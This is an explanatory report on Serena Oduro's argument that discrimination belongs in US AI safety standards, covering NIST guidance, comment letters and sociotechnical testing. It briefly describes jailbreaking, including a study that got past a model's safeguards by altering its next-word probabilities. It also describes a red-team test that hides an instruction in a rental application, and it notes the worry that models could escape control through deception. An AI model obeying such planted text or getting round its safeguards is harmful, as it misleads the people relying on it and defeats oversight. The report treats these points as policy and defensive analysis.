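# Serena Oduro on civil rights and AI safety in US policy

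## Who Serena Oduro is and what the policy dispute is about

Serena Oduro is policy manager at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology and automation. Her work concerns a dispute over what "AI safety" should mean in US policy. Some policymakers and researchers start from harms AI has already done, such as software that ranks job applicants lower because they are women. Others start from what the most capable models could do next, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Oduro argues that bias and discrimination should be central to AI safety standards and that the government should not separate them from security risks. In the texts she has signed, she criticises the scope and priorities of safety policy but does not argue that catastrophic risk is unreal.

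### From Greenlining to Data & Society

Oduro studied history at Seattle University. *Serena Oduro*, her contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, traces her interest in "race-conscious technology policy" to genocide studies and technology ethics. In 2020 and 2021 she was a fellow at the Greenlining Institute, a California group that campaigns for racial and economic justice. *Serena Oduro*, a profile from those years by metaLAB at Harvard, lists Black feminism, African philosophy and AI regulation among her subjects.

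At Greenlining, Oduro supported the Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021 (AB 13), a California bill that the institute sponsored. The bill defined an automated decision system as one that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation that supports or replaces a human decision about people. Greenlining argued for the bill in *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)* (2021) by citing past failures of such systems. In Arkansas, Medicaid recipients lost home care and nursing visits because of errors in an algorithm, and they had no effective way to challenge the result. In Michigan, a $47 million system wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and many of them paid heavy fines, went bankrupt or lost their homes.

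AB 13 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. Assemblymember Ed Chau's original *Assembly Bill (AB) 13* (2021) proposed that any California business providing people with an automated decision system should continually test it for bias. Amendments on 25 March 2021 limited the bill to state purchasing but would still have required vendors of high-risk systems to submit an impact assessment (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 13 (Chau)*, 2021). The June version dropped that requirement and would only have had state agencies "encourage" bidders to include an assessment (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 13 (Chau)*, 2021). The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed even this version, and the bill stalled in the Senate in August 2021. Greenlining later sponsored another bill, AB 302, to revive one part of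 AB 13, an inventory of the state's high-risk systems (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 302 SJUD Analysis*).

Oduro moved to Data & Society as a research analyst and later became a senior policy analyst on federal questions. An earlier version of her Data & Society staff biography, *Serena Oduro*, says she leads the organisation's involvement in the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body created in 2023. The current version says she leads the organisation's work on state policy.

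Both biographies call her approach "sociotechnical and rights-forward". A sociotechnical approach means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. A rights-forward approach, more commonly called rights-based governance, means making AI policy by starting from people's legal and human rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and from the harms that violate them.

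### Discrimination and the impact assessment

A widely used health-care algorithm shows the kind of harm at issue. It was meant to find patients with high medical needs so that they could get help early, and it estimated future need from the cost of each patient's past care. Black patients generally have less access to care, so their past care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores, and they lost priority for help they needed. The White House recounts the case in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from October 2022. Researchers showed that predicting a different measure, such as active chronic conditions, reduced the bias.

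The main tool Oduro's early work proposes against such harm is the algorithmic impact assessment. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) write in the *Patterns* article *Obligations to assess* that it aims to identify potential harm or discrimination before or during a system's development and deployment. Under AB 13, vendors would have reported a system's purpose, how its inputs lead to its outputs, and what independent tests they had arranged. They would also have listed possible unequal effects on groups that California civil rights law protects and advised on how to avoid them. The Blueprint goes further on follow-up by calling for assessments that specify who carries them out, who evaluates the system and how corrections are made, and that are public whenever possible.

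Oduro returned to the subject in June 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for advice on holding AI developers accountable. She and her colleagues Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf signed Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023). They distinguish audits, which check whether a system meets a set standard, often the developer's own claim, from assessments, which examine how the system affects people, communities or the environment. If the health-care algorithm's maker had claimed only that it forecast costs, an audit of that claim might have found nothing wrong. They consider certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system met published criteria, useful to buyers but not a substitute for an audit or an assessment.

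Oduro, Singh and Metcalf accept that developers will inevitably assess their own systems, but they worry about developers alone choosing the measures. They propose that developers file their documentation, or a summary of it, with a federal agency. The agency would require consultation with the people a system might affect, make developers fix harms that a design change could reduce, and publish parts of the file. Communities could then use the published parts to contest a system, including in court. Timing also matters, because an assessment just before launch may come too late to change the design.

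They also ask for means of redress, because the usual routes to justice often fail people harmed by algorithms. A person may never learn that an algorithm was behind a police stop or a lost benefit, and trade secret protection makes the harm hard to prove. All their examples are of present harms, including "racist and sexist facial recognition systems" and error-prone decisions about public benefits.

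The *Patterns* article is more cautious about the method than this programme might suggest. It compares AB 13 with a bill in Congress, a New York City law on hiring software and the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. These measures mostly test for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group. Under the usual four-fifths rule of thumb, a practice looks suspect if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the other group's. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails.

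Oduro and colleagues object that the rule lacks a clear empirical basis, and that statistical tests often treat race as a fixed attribute when it is a social construct. That mistake encourages the false belief that deleting race from the data makes a system fair. In the health-care case, data on past costs was enough to reproduce the disparity.

Their criticism leaves a gap. They concede that developers have no guidelines for analysing the discriminatory effects of their algorithms, and that many European data practices bar collection of the demographic data a test would need. Without an agreed method, a legal duty to assess these effects could easily produce little more than paperwork. As a partial answer, the NTIA comment proposes government funding for research on methods, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, among the bodies to support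 it.

### The frontier-risk framing

People who put frontier risk first worry about a different kind of system. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The US government called such a model a "dual-use foundation model" if it could also seriously threaten security or public safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of the danger. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically, for use in powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The order applies the term even to models whose developers have added safeguards against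 these uses.

The case for acting before such harms occur is that some of them would leave no good chance to learn afterwards. A regulator can collect complaints about a lending tool and order a correction, but no one wants to wait for people to be harmed by a pathogen before acting. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, gave the official reasoning at a think-tank event, published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She argued that the stakes were high and that capabilities were advancing fast and repeatedly surprising even the developers. She also said that the government had expertise in cyber defence and biological risk to offer companies, and that protecting national security and public safety was "a pretty core government function".

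Kelly said her institute concentrated on frontier models because older kinds of machine learning had been in use for a long time and existing regulators already had authority over, for example, lending and employment decisions. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf also want existing rules in each sector to be the foundation for new ones, but they think those rules may need updating. They describe people who cannot discover or prove how an algorithm affected them, which is a reason to doubt that existing authority is enough.

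Impact assessments and tests for weapons knowledge are both meant to catch harm before release. The dispute is over which harms to test for and how much say the people at risk should have in defining those harms.

### One order, two agendas

Executive Order 14110 contained both programmes. The first of its eight principles required AI to be "safe and secure" and named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the pressing risks. The fourth committed the administration to equity and civil rights and cited discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare". Even the order's definition of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully, covered discriminatory outputs as well as misuse. A later section, which HackerNoon reposted as *Biden Order Strengthens Civil Rights Protections in AI Systems*, required a report on AI in criminal justice that covered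 police surveillance, predictive policing and pretrial risk scores.

NIST's main assignment came from the section on safety and security. Within 270 days, it had to write a companion for generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework, and another on secure software development. It had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity named as examples. It also had to write red-teaming guidelines, especially for dual-use foundation models, and help provide places to run such tests.

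The order's reporting rules focused more on frontier risk. Developers of potential dual-use models had to give the government their red-team results. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, this rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before NIST finished its guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. That interim list omitted discrimination, although the order's definition of red teaming included it.

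The US AI Safety Institute began with a wider brief. When the government announced it on 1 November 2023, its planned work included "mitigating algorithmic discrimination", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a summit in Britain the same day that the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The institute's own description, published by NIST (2024), gave its purpose as to "advance the science of AI safety" and to "address the risks posed by advanced AI systems". That wording does not mention discrimination, but it could cover it. A strategy document of May 2024 was more explicit, and ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists individual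 rights alongside national security and public safety in its account of the institute's work. Civil rights advocates who asked the institute to work on discrimination were therefore asking for something its founders had promised.

Data & Society had pressed for such a promise before the order existed. With four other groups, it signed Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), which carries the organisations' names but not Oduro's. The five groups wanted regular anti-discrimination testing in areas such as housing and lending, and a technology office inside the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. They also wanted companies to search for less discriminatory versions of their models. The groups argue that developers can usually find one that is just as accurate, because many different models fit the same data about equally well.

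When Biden signed the order, Data & Society again responded as an organisation. *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023), an unsigned text for an online event on 7 November, welcomed the attention to "pressing real-world harms" and the binding rules for the government's own use of AI, but questioned whether agencies would get money and staff quickly enough. Executive director Janet Haven and policy director Brian Chen spoke at the event, with Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two of the Blueprint's co-authors. Oduro was not among the speakers, and she has no known statement of her own on the signing.

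### Timeline, October 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The administration announces the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.
- **February 2024:** The institute gains a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and civil society bodies. The same month, Data & Society sends NIST a comment on testing.
- **21 May 2024:** The Commerce Department publishes the institute's strategic vision.
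- **26 July 2024:** The institute releases draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. A further order that month, in Federal Register (2025), instructs officials to review all actions taken under it.
- **June 2025:** The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*.
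- **2026:** Oduro leads Data & Society's policy work in the states.

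## The argument that discrimination is part of AI safety

On 26 July 2024, 270 days after Executive Order 14110, NIST released the US AI Safety Institute's first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft deals with misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. NIST left out bias and discrimination. Oduro replied in September with an essay arguing that this was a mistake, and several organisations made related arguments in formal comments to the agency.

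### What NIST put in and left out

The draft covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of real adults who did not consent. It advises developers to begin with "threat profiles", which each name a malicious actor, the harmful task they might attempt, and the model abilities that would help. One profile might describe a person without scientific training who wants to make a pathogen. The developer estimates how much more that person could do with the model than with existing tools, and how often people might try. It then decides how much risk is unacceptable, tests the model and adds safeguards before release.

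NIST wrote that the draft did not address "other important risks from foundation models, such as bias, discrimination, and hallucination". (Hallucination means confidently producing false content.) It told developers to manage those risks too, and referred them to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, its own AI Risk Management Framework and that framework's new companion for generative AI. NIST published the companion, usually called the Generative AI Profile, the same day as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The agency therefore agreed that discrimination mattered, but its critics objected to leaving the subject to other documents.

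### Oduro's essay

Oduro (2024), in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, starts with misuse, the draft's own topic. She argues that people can misuse models to discriminate, either to further violence against minority groups or, in the case of hostile states, to sow division. Her example is Russia's use of social media algorithms to inflame social divisions around the 2016 US election. It shows that a state has used prejudice as a weapon, which makes discrimination hard to exclude from national security. But the Russian campaign came years before today's foundation models, so it provides little evidence of how much such a model would add to a propagandist's existing tools, which is what NIST asks developers to estimate.

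Oduro next considers two harms that NIST did include, sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults. She writes that both are "rooted in gender-based violence" and that nobody can understand or address them effectively without that context. More generally, she argues that discrimination is a basic influence on society that states and individuals can exploit to threaten people's safety. She concludes that standards should treat it as "a cross-cutting central issue" and that bias and discrimination "do not belong in a separate bucket".

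These premises support part of that conclusion better than the rest. Deliberate discrimination fits NIST's method with little adjustment. An extremist group that wants a model to write personalised threats to members of a religious minority has a motive, a task and a use for the model's abilities, so a developer could write a threat profile for it. The health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores involved no malicious actor, so there would be nobody to profile. Most of the harms in Oduro's earlier work, such as biased hiring software and wrongful benefit decisions, are also unintended. Her general premise explains why existing prejudice makes a deliberate attack more damaging, but it does not show that guidance on malicious users should also cover a hospital's choice of data.

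Oduro writes that if risk management guidelines will not contain detailed guidance on discrimination, other bodies with the necessary authority and mix of disciplines must produce it. She suggests the AI Safety Institute and another NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). She worries that the technology industry's dominance, a narrow focus on testing models, and the treatment of discrimination as its own issue area could prevent either from doing so. She is therefore objecting both to one document's scope and to the lack of a place for the detailed work.

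### The joint comment

Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, made a fuller case in a joint comment to NIST. The comment lists Miranda Bogen of CDT and Brian Chen of Data & Society as contacts. It cites an essay by Oduro and Tamara Kneese, but the arguments are those of the two organisations.

CDT and Data & Society describe how a malicious user could deliberately discriminate by exploiting biases already in a model, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data), or "jailbreaking" it with prompts that get around its safeguards. The user might aim to spread stereotypes, confirm other people's prejudices, or discriminate in handing out resources. The two organizations cite an experiment in which Hangfan Zhang and colleagues bypassed a model's safeguards by altering the probabilities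 it uses to pick its next word. The model then responded to requests such as one for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.

That experiment shows that a determined user could get such material, but it did not measure how often anyone tries. The two organisations go further and say that, compared with other kinds of misuse, risks of bias, discrimination and inaccurate information are probably "just as prevalent, if not more so", but they give no figures. Their claim is easy to believe when these risks are compared with biological attacks, but much less obvious when they are compared with phishing.

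They also worry that NIST's exclusion could lead developers to conclude that they "should care less about misuse that disproportionately harms marginalized groups". NIST had told developers to manage discrimination as well, so the draft did not permit them to ignore it. A company short of staff could still put the Safety Institute's list first, but the comment does not establish whether any did.

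A more practical argument is that the safeguards themselves may work worse for some groups. Rachel Hong and colleagues, whom the comment cites, found that automated filtering of image data often removes a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. CDT and Data & Society warn that new tools for detecting AI-made intimate images could similarly work badly for this group. Filtering training data and detecting abuse are different tasks, so the finding may not carry over. But this argument doesn't depend on a theory of why people attack others. A detector that misses abusive images of gay men fails at the job NIST wants it to do, and a developer will discover this only by comparing its performance across groups, so in this case testing for bias is part of testing for safety.

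### Three cases

CDT and Data & Society argue that the harms in NIST's draft are inseparable from discrimination, bias and hallucination, though they accept that each harm needs somewhat different tests and defences. The argument is stronger for some harms than for others.

The link between discrimination and AI safety is well supported for non-consensual intimate imagery. CDT and Data & Society report that this abuse disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people and grows out of existing patterns of partner violence. They add that an estimated 96 per cent of deepfake videos online contain non-consensual intimate depictions. That figure dates from 2019, before the current generation of image and video models, and it doesn't measure who appears in the videos, so it cannot establish the gender gap by itself. Other sources support the gap, including NIST, which wrote in the Generative AI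 Profile that such imagery "disproportionately impacts women and sexual minorities".

A developer who knows this should check the detector on images of the people whom abusers target most, and can ask advocates against gender-based violence to tell testers how abusers behave. Some safeguards depend less on that knowledge. A model that refuses every request to undress a real person in a photograph protects anyone pictured, whatever the abuser's motive.

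Phishing means tricking people with fraudulent messages, for example to obtain their passwords. CDT and Data & Society cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and say that different types of phishing disproportionately target different age groups. They write that this "arguably reflects unequal access to tech information". A warning designed for students may therefore do little for pensioners, and a developer that tests only one kind of scam will miss victims of other kinds.

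Unequal exposure is not the same as discrimination, though. A fraudster may choose older people because they have savings, or younger people because they shop on a particular app. The claim that such a difference in targets is a social injustice relies mostly on the word "arguably". Other cyberattacks have even less to do with group differences. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a power station, the defence is to fix the flaw, even if a blackout would hurt poor households most.

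CDT and Data & Society say that fully understanding even seemingly technical harms, such as biological weapons attacks, requires considering who attempts them, what motivates those people and how the harms affect society. They recommend bringing in epidemiologists and public health experts, who know how diseases spread through communities. They also warn that a test team made up only of specialists in altering pathogens might overlook a model's ability to spread disinformation during an outbreak.

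This is a good reason to consult more kinds of experts when testing models, but it does not show that discrimination matters to prevention. The comment gives no example in which knowledge of bias would change how a developer stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen. An attacker might hate a particular ethnic group, but the developer would block the same dangerous instructions whatever the attacker's motive.

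NIST made a similar distinction in the Generative AI Profile, which matched each risk with the qualities of trustworthy AI that it affects. It linked one of those qualities, "fair with harmful bias managed", to abusive imagery, false content and over-reliance on AI, but not to weapons information or information security, which includes phishing. Discrimination is therefore part of several kinds of safety work, but the evidence these organisations offered does not show that it is part of all of them.

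### Bias as a security weakness

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, made a security argument for closing that gap. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), dated 9 September, asked NIST to include bias and discrimination in the guidance because attackers can exploit them. An attacker can use a model's biases to reconstruct parts of the model or its training data. An attacker who can tamper with a model, such as one used in financial services, may add new biases that change how businesses and consumers behave and destabilize markets. Bias can also produce wrong results in the developer's own tests and hide dangers from the testers.

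This argument puts bias within the subject of NIST AI 800-1 without appealing to civil rights, but it uses "bias" in a broader, statistical sense. A skew that an attacker plants in a trading model may harm no protected group, and a developer could remove it without fixing a discriminatory lending model. EPIC gives NIST a good reason to cover the manipulation of models, but its security examples do less to support Oduro's point about discrimination against people.

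### The case for a limited scope

A guide to misuse can reasonably leave out some serious risks. NIST's method depends on imagining an adversary, and unintended discrimination doesn't involve one. It requires other methods, such as comparing error rates between groups or asking affected people what went wrong. Covering both approaches in one document could make it harder to explain either well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit concerned mainly with the danger of losing control of advanced AI. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI observed that the draft concentrated on malicious users and noted a need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The criticism was mild, and MIRI praised the draft as an important step. The comment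 matters to the dispute because it shows that NIST had not simply chosen catastrophic risks over present harms. NIST had left out misalignment, a central worry of the people most concerned about catastrophe, but included abusive imagery, which it described as a current harm.

NIST could also reply that it had covered discrimination elsewhere. Its Generative AI Profile lists "harmful bias or homogenization" (homogenization means that outputs become too uniform) among twelve risks. Its examples include image generators that show too few women, racial minorities and disabled people when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. Language models may also work less well in some dialects, leaving speakers of those dialects who trust the models as much as other users do worse off than if they had used no AI. NIST limited the Profile to risks with existing evidence and left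 out speculative dangers from more advanced future systems, which is close to Oduro's own emphasis on documented harm.

NIST was cautious, however, about when a difference between groups counts as a harm. It explained in a footnote that this judgement needs a baseline and that people disagree about the right one. It therefore highlighted cases in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would be without it. This is narrower than the disparate-impact approach, which compares one group's results with another's. A tool that helps all patients but helps white patients twice as much would raise an obvious question under disparate impact, but it might not be one of NIST's clear examples.

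Oduro credits the Profile with offering a glimpse of how standards can deal with discrimination, and mentions its advice to monitor systems continuously for effects on sub-populations. But she criticizes NIST for making the actions on harmful bias less specific between the April 2024 draft and the final version, including those on multidisciplinary expertise in risk assessment, participatory methods and ways to evaluate discrimination.

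The claim is plausible, but her essay does not prove it. The April draft had more than 400 possible actions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, and Oduro accepts that NIST had to shorten it. She does not quote the suggested actions from either version, so a reader cannot tell from the essay how much NIST removed or whether it cut the advice on bias more heavily than the rest. Bias stayed on the list of risks. The draft had a category for "toxicity, bias, and homogenization", as the legal news site JD Supra reported, while the final version has one for harmful bias and puts hateful content under a separate heading. NIST says the final actions mainly address governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. Discrimination can come up under each of these, but none is specifically about it.

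The division of labour inside NIST gives some support to Oduro's bucket metaphor. The misuse guidance was published under the AI Safety Institute's name, while the Profile lists the AI Innovation Lab, another part of NIST, as its contact. Even within the Profile, NIST suggested that organisations could classify harmful bias under technical malfunctions and abusive imagery under misuse, although it noted that some risks cross these categories. NIST can take discrimination seriously and still have two documents, but the separation becomes a problem if the people who design safeguards against misuse never read the document about bias, as the example of the faulty image detector shows.

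### The second draft

NIST published a revised version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. Its scope section no longer names bias, discrimination or hallucination. The section says only that the document "does not address all important risks from foundation models", and again refers developers to the Blueprint, the Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile. A footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety, so MIRI's subject also remained out of scope.

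The additions mostly concern security. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists long new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cybersecurity, another on measuring misuse risk, and more advice for open models and for companies other than the original developer. It also stresses "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what people could already do. None of the listed changes concerns bias. In a small change of wording, the introduction now refers to "harmful or dangerous content", with sexual images of children and non-consenting adults as examples. This may help Oduro's side, because a developer could read the phrase as covering material that incites violence against a minority, though NIST does not say so.

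CDT responded to the second draft in March 2025, this time without Data & Society, and its view of the scope had softened. In the joint comment, it had called the exclusion of discriminatory misuse "a significant failure". It now called the new draft "a marked improvement" and accepted that covering every type of risk in one document would be impractical. It thanked NIST for making the limits more explicit, although the first draft had named bias and discrimination and the second did not. CDT itself noted that the guidance would not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination.

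CDT still asked NIST to recommend that developers consult social scientists, and it insisted that the exclusion should not discourage anyone from working on the omitted risks. It also pointed out that much of NIST's advice would be useful for addressing those risks. A developer that anticipates harms, plans for them, tests thoroughly before release and keeps monitoring afterwards can do the same for discrimination if it decides to look for it.

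## How AI systems should be tested

In two 2024 texts signed with colleagues, Oduro argues that testing a model by itself cannot show that it is safe, because whether it does harm depends partly on who uses it, for what purpose and in which institution.

In February 2024, Oduro, Jacob Metcalf, Ranjit Singh, Briana Vecchione and Meg Young signed Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments*. NIST had asked for advice on its tasks under Executive Order 14110. They work within the order, and close by calling broad participation essential "to achieve the vision for AI established in EO 14110". In a policy brief from May, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese write that "technical assessments alone are insufficient to govern AI" and ask the government to bring in people from the humanities and social sciences. They add that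 the brief is "not meant to devalue technical interventions".

Both texts use the sociotechnical approach. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Oduro's colleagues Chen and Metcalf, traces the idea to British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but it broke up the small teams in which the miners had worked and taken pride, and discontent and slowdowns erased the gains. An engineer who inspected only the machines would have missed this problem. Chen and Metcalf describe sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to establish whether a system works reliably.

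### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare them. The February signatories accept that benchmarks measure relative performance, but they object that a general score is little guide to whether a system suits its intended job, "which is where harm actually happens". A model might score higher than other models on law-exam questions and still misread a rent receipt. The signatories also warn that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is a danger if regulators use benchmark scores to decide which products may be sold.

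They add that some benchmark data is harmful, and point out that NIST's face recognition test contained mugshots of minors accused of crimes. This is a weaker argument against benchmarks in general, because a careful tester could replace the data but would still face the mismatch between a general test and a particular use.

In Data & Society's comment, the signatories call red teaming, which comes from cybersecurity, a valuable method. They write that it works best when testers know what kind of flaw they are looking for, when outside groups have access to the system, and when it is part of a broader assessment. Someone must also commit the resources to fix what the testers find. Although a red team can establish that a chatbot will write a racist joke, it will not discover that a housing office has stopped reading applications because the chatbot's summaries are convenient. The signatories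 therefore want NIST to combine red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

They think the biggest obstacles to good audits are "often not technical". An auditor working for a customer needs access to the model, but the developer controls that access, and contracts and regulations seldom require the developer to grant it. NIST cannot rewrite contracts, so they suggest it publish templates for these relationships. They also suspect that practice will resolve the technical difficulty of explaining how models reach their answers, but they give no evidence for this.

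### Two car crashes

Oduro and Kneese take their first case from Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a short workshop paper that compares a well-known list of technical safety problems with selected real failures. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Oduro and Kneese write that both vehicles had "appropriate technical safety measures" and that the crashes happened because human operators used them rarely or hesitantly.

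The official investigations support only part of this account. In Tempe, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but "rarely did so", and the company had removed the second operator from its test cars. But the driving system also failed. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its design ruled out emergency braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

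NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause of the Williston crash as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot's design had let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. Raji and Dobbe note that the car also failed to recognise the coming crash, so it didn't warn him or brake.

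Better software tests might have caught some of these faults, but they would not have revealed that Uber's operator was watching television or that her managers were not checking. Uber's system was still in development and the company expected it to fail sometimes, so safety depended on the human backup. The two accidents show that testing the software alone can miss a fatal weakness, though they were selected and cannot show how common such failures are.

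### A self-study and the housing audits

Oduro and Kneese's example for generative AI is a University of Washington study in which seven accessibility researchers, some of them disabled, used tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney for their own needs from March to June 2023. The researchers kept notes, met weekly and analysed one another's entries for common themes (Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues, 2023, *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*).

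The researchers report their results as composite portraits. One asked an AI tool to summarise a paper they knew well. The summary made the paper seem to recommend that designers consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people, which distorted the finding into a familiar prejudice. Another asked for pictures of happy disabled people and kept getting party scenes with inaccurate assistive devices. The tools also helped an autistic researcher, who felt "immense relief" when GPT-4 rewrote their work messages, although trusted peers often preferred the originals.

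The study had no comparison group and did not measure how often such errors occur. Far more capable models have since replaced the tools it examined. The study is useful because it found errors that a tester might not think to look for. A developer could turn the caregiver mistake into a test and run it on a thousand summaries. Glazko and colleagues ask for more systematic evaluations.

The housing audits are stronger evidence because they measured discrimination nationally. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces them to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers studied discrimination together and residents collected some of the data. In the 1970s, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sponsored large audits with community groups and local researchers. These audits exposed discrimination against Black renters and buyers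 across the country and influenced federal policy.

The basic method is the paired test, in which two people, one white and one from a minority, pose as equally qualified home seekers, ask about the same advertised home and separately record what happens. HUD's 2012 study ran 8,047 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas, according to its *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) found that Black renters were told about 11.4 per cent fewer available units than equally qualified white renters. A single applicant would seldom notice this difference, nor would an inspector who read only the agent's written policy.

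Oduro and Kneese want methods similar to paired testing for algorithms that approve tenants. But HUD explains that testers cannot legally submit false rental applications, so paired testing stops just before tenant screening begins. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" view and report the same problem in hiring. In one review of more than 100 audit studies, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurs after the first callback. They also describe how partnerships with communities faded as academics sought more statistical rigour. The audits' success is therefore good evidence for testing in the field, but it does not show that community participation made the results more accurate.

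### Three layers and a tenant-screening tool

The brief also draws on a scheme from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose three layers of evaluation:

- **Capability:** what the model and its technical parts can do in isolation.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system.
- **Systemic impact:** how the system affects institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

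Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most belonged to the capability layer, and three quarters examined text. Among 83 evaluations of how AI represents social groups, they found none that covered characteristics such as age, religion or social class. They did not study whether developers who use all three layers prevent more harm. Language technology researchers still draw on the scheme, as in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

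Suppose a company builds a tenant-screening tool on a general model. The tool reads an application, a credit report and court records, and rates each applicant "accept", "borderline" or "refuse".

At the capability layer, the developer could feed the tool thousands of invented applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the ratings. Because false applications in a test copy deceive no landlord, this would extend paired testing to the stage that HUD's testers cannot reach. Other tests would show whether the tool mistakes a dismissed eviction case for one the tenant lost, or confuses two people with the same name. A red team could write an applicant's letter with a hidden instruction for the model to answer "accept".

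Suppose the tool passes, and rates 20 of every 100 white applicants and 20 of every 100 equally qualified Black applicants "borderline". Agents make the final decision in these cases. If they accept 15 of the 20 white applicants but only 8 of the 20 Black applicants, the process discriminates even though the tool rated both groups alike. An experiment with real agents and invented applicants could reveal this before launch.

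Such an experiment would also show which settings agents actually use. Vecchione and colleagues recall that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. The ACLU had used the product's default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon objected that it should have used the recommended 99 per cent.

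The systemic layer covers effects that no single landlord can see. If most landlords in a city use the same tool, one mistake in a court record could shut an applicant out of most of the market, whereas with a mix of tools the applicant might have lost only one flat. To detect this, researchers would need data from many landlords over time, including where rejected applicants ended up living.

### Hiring, procurement and standards

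Oduro and Kneese make three recommendations to the federal government. Agencies should hire experts in the humanities and social sciences, including some without technical training. When agencies buy AI systems, they should require vendors to carry out sociotechnical evaluations. Everyone who writes government standards for AI, including the US AI Safety Institute, should consult these experts and use their methods alongside technical methods.

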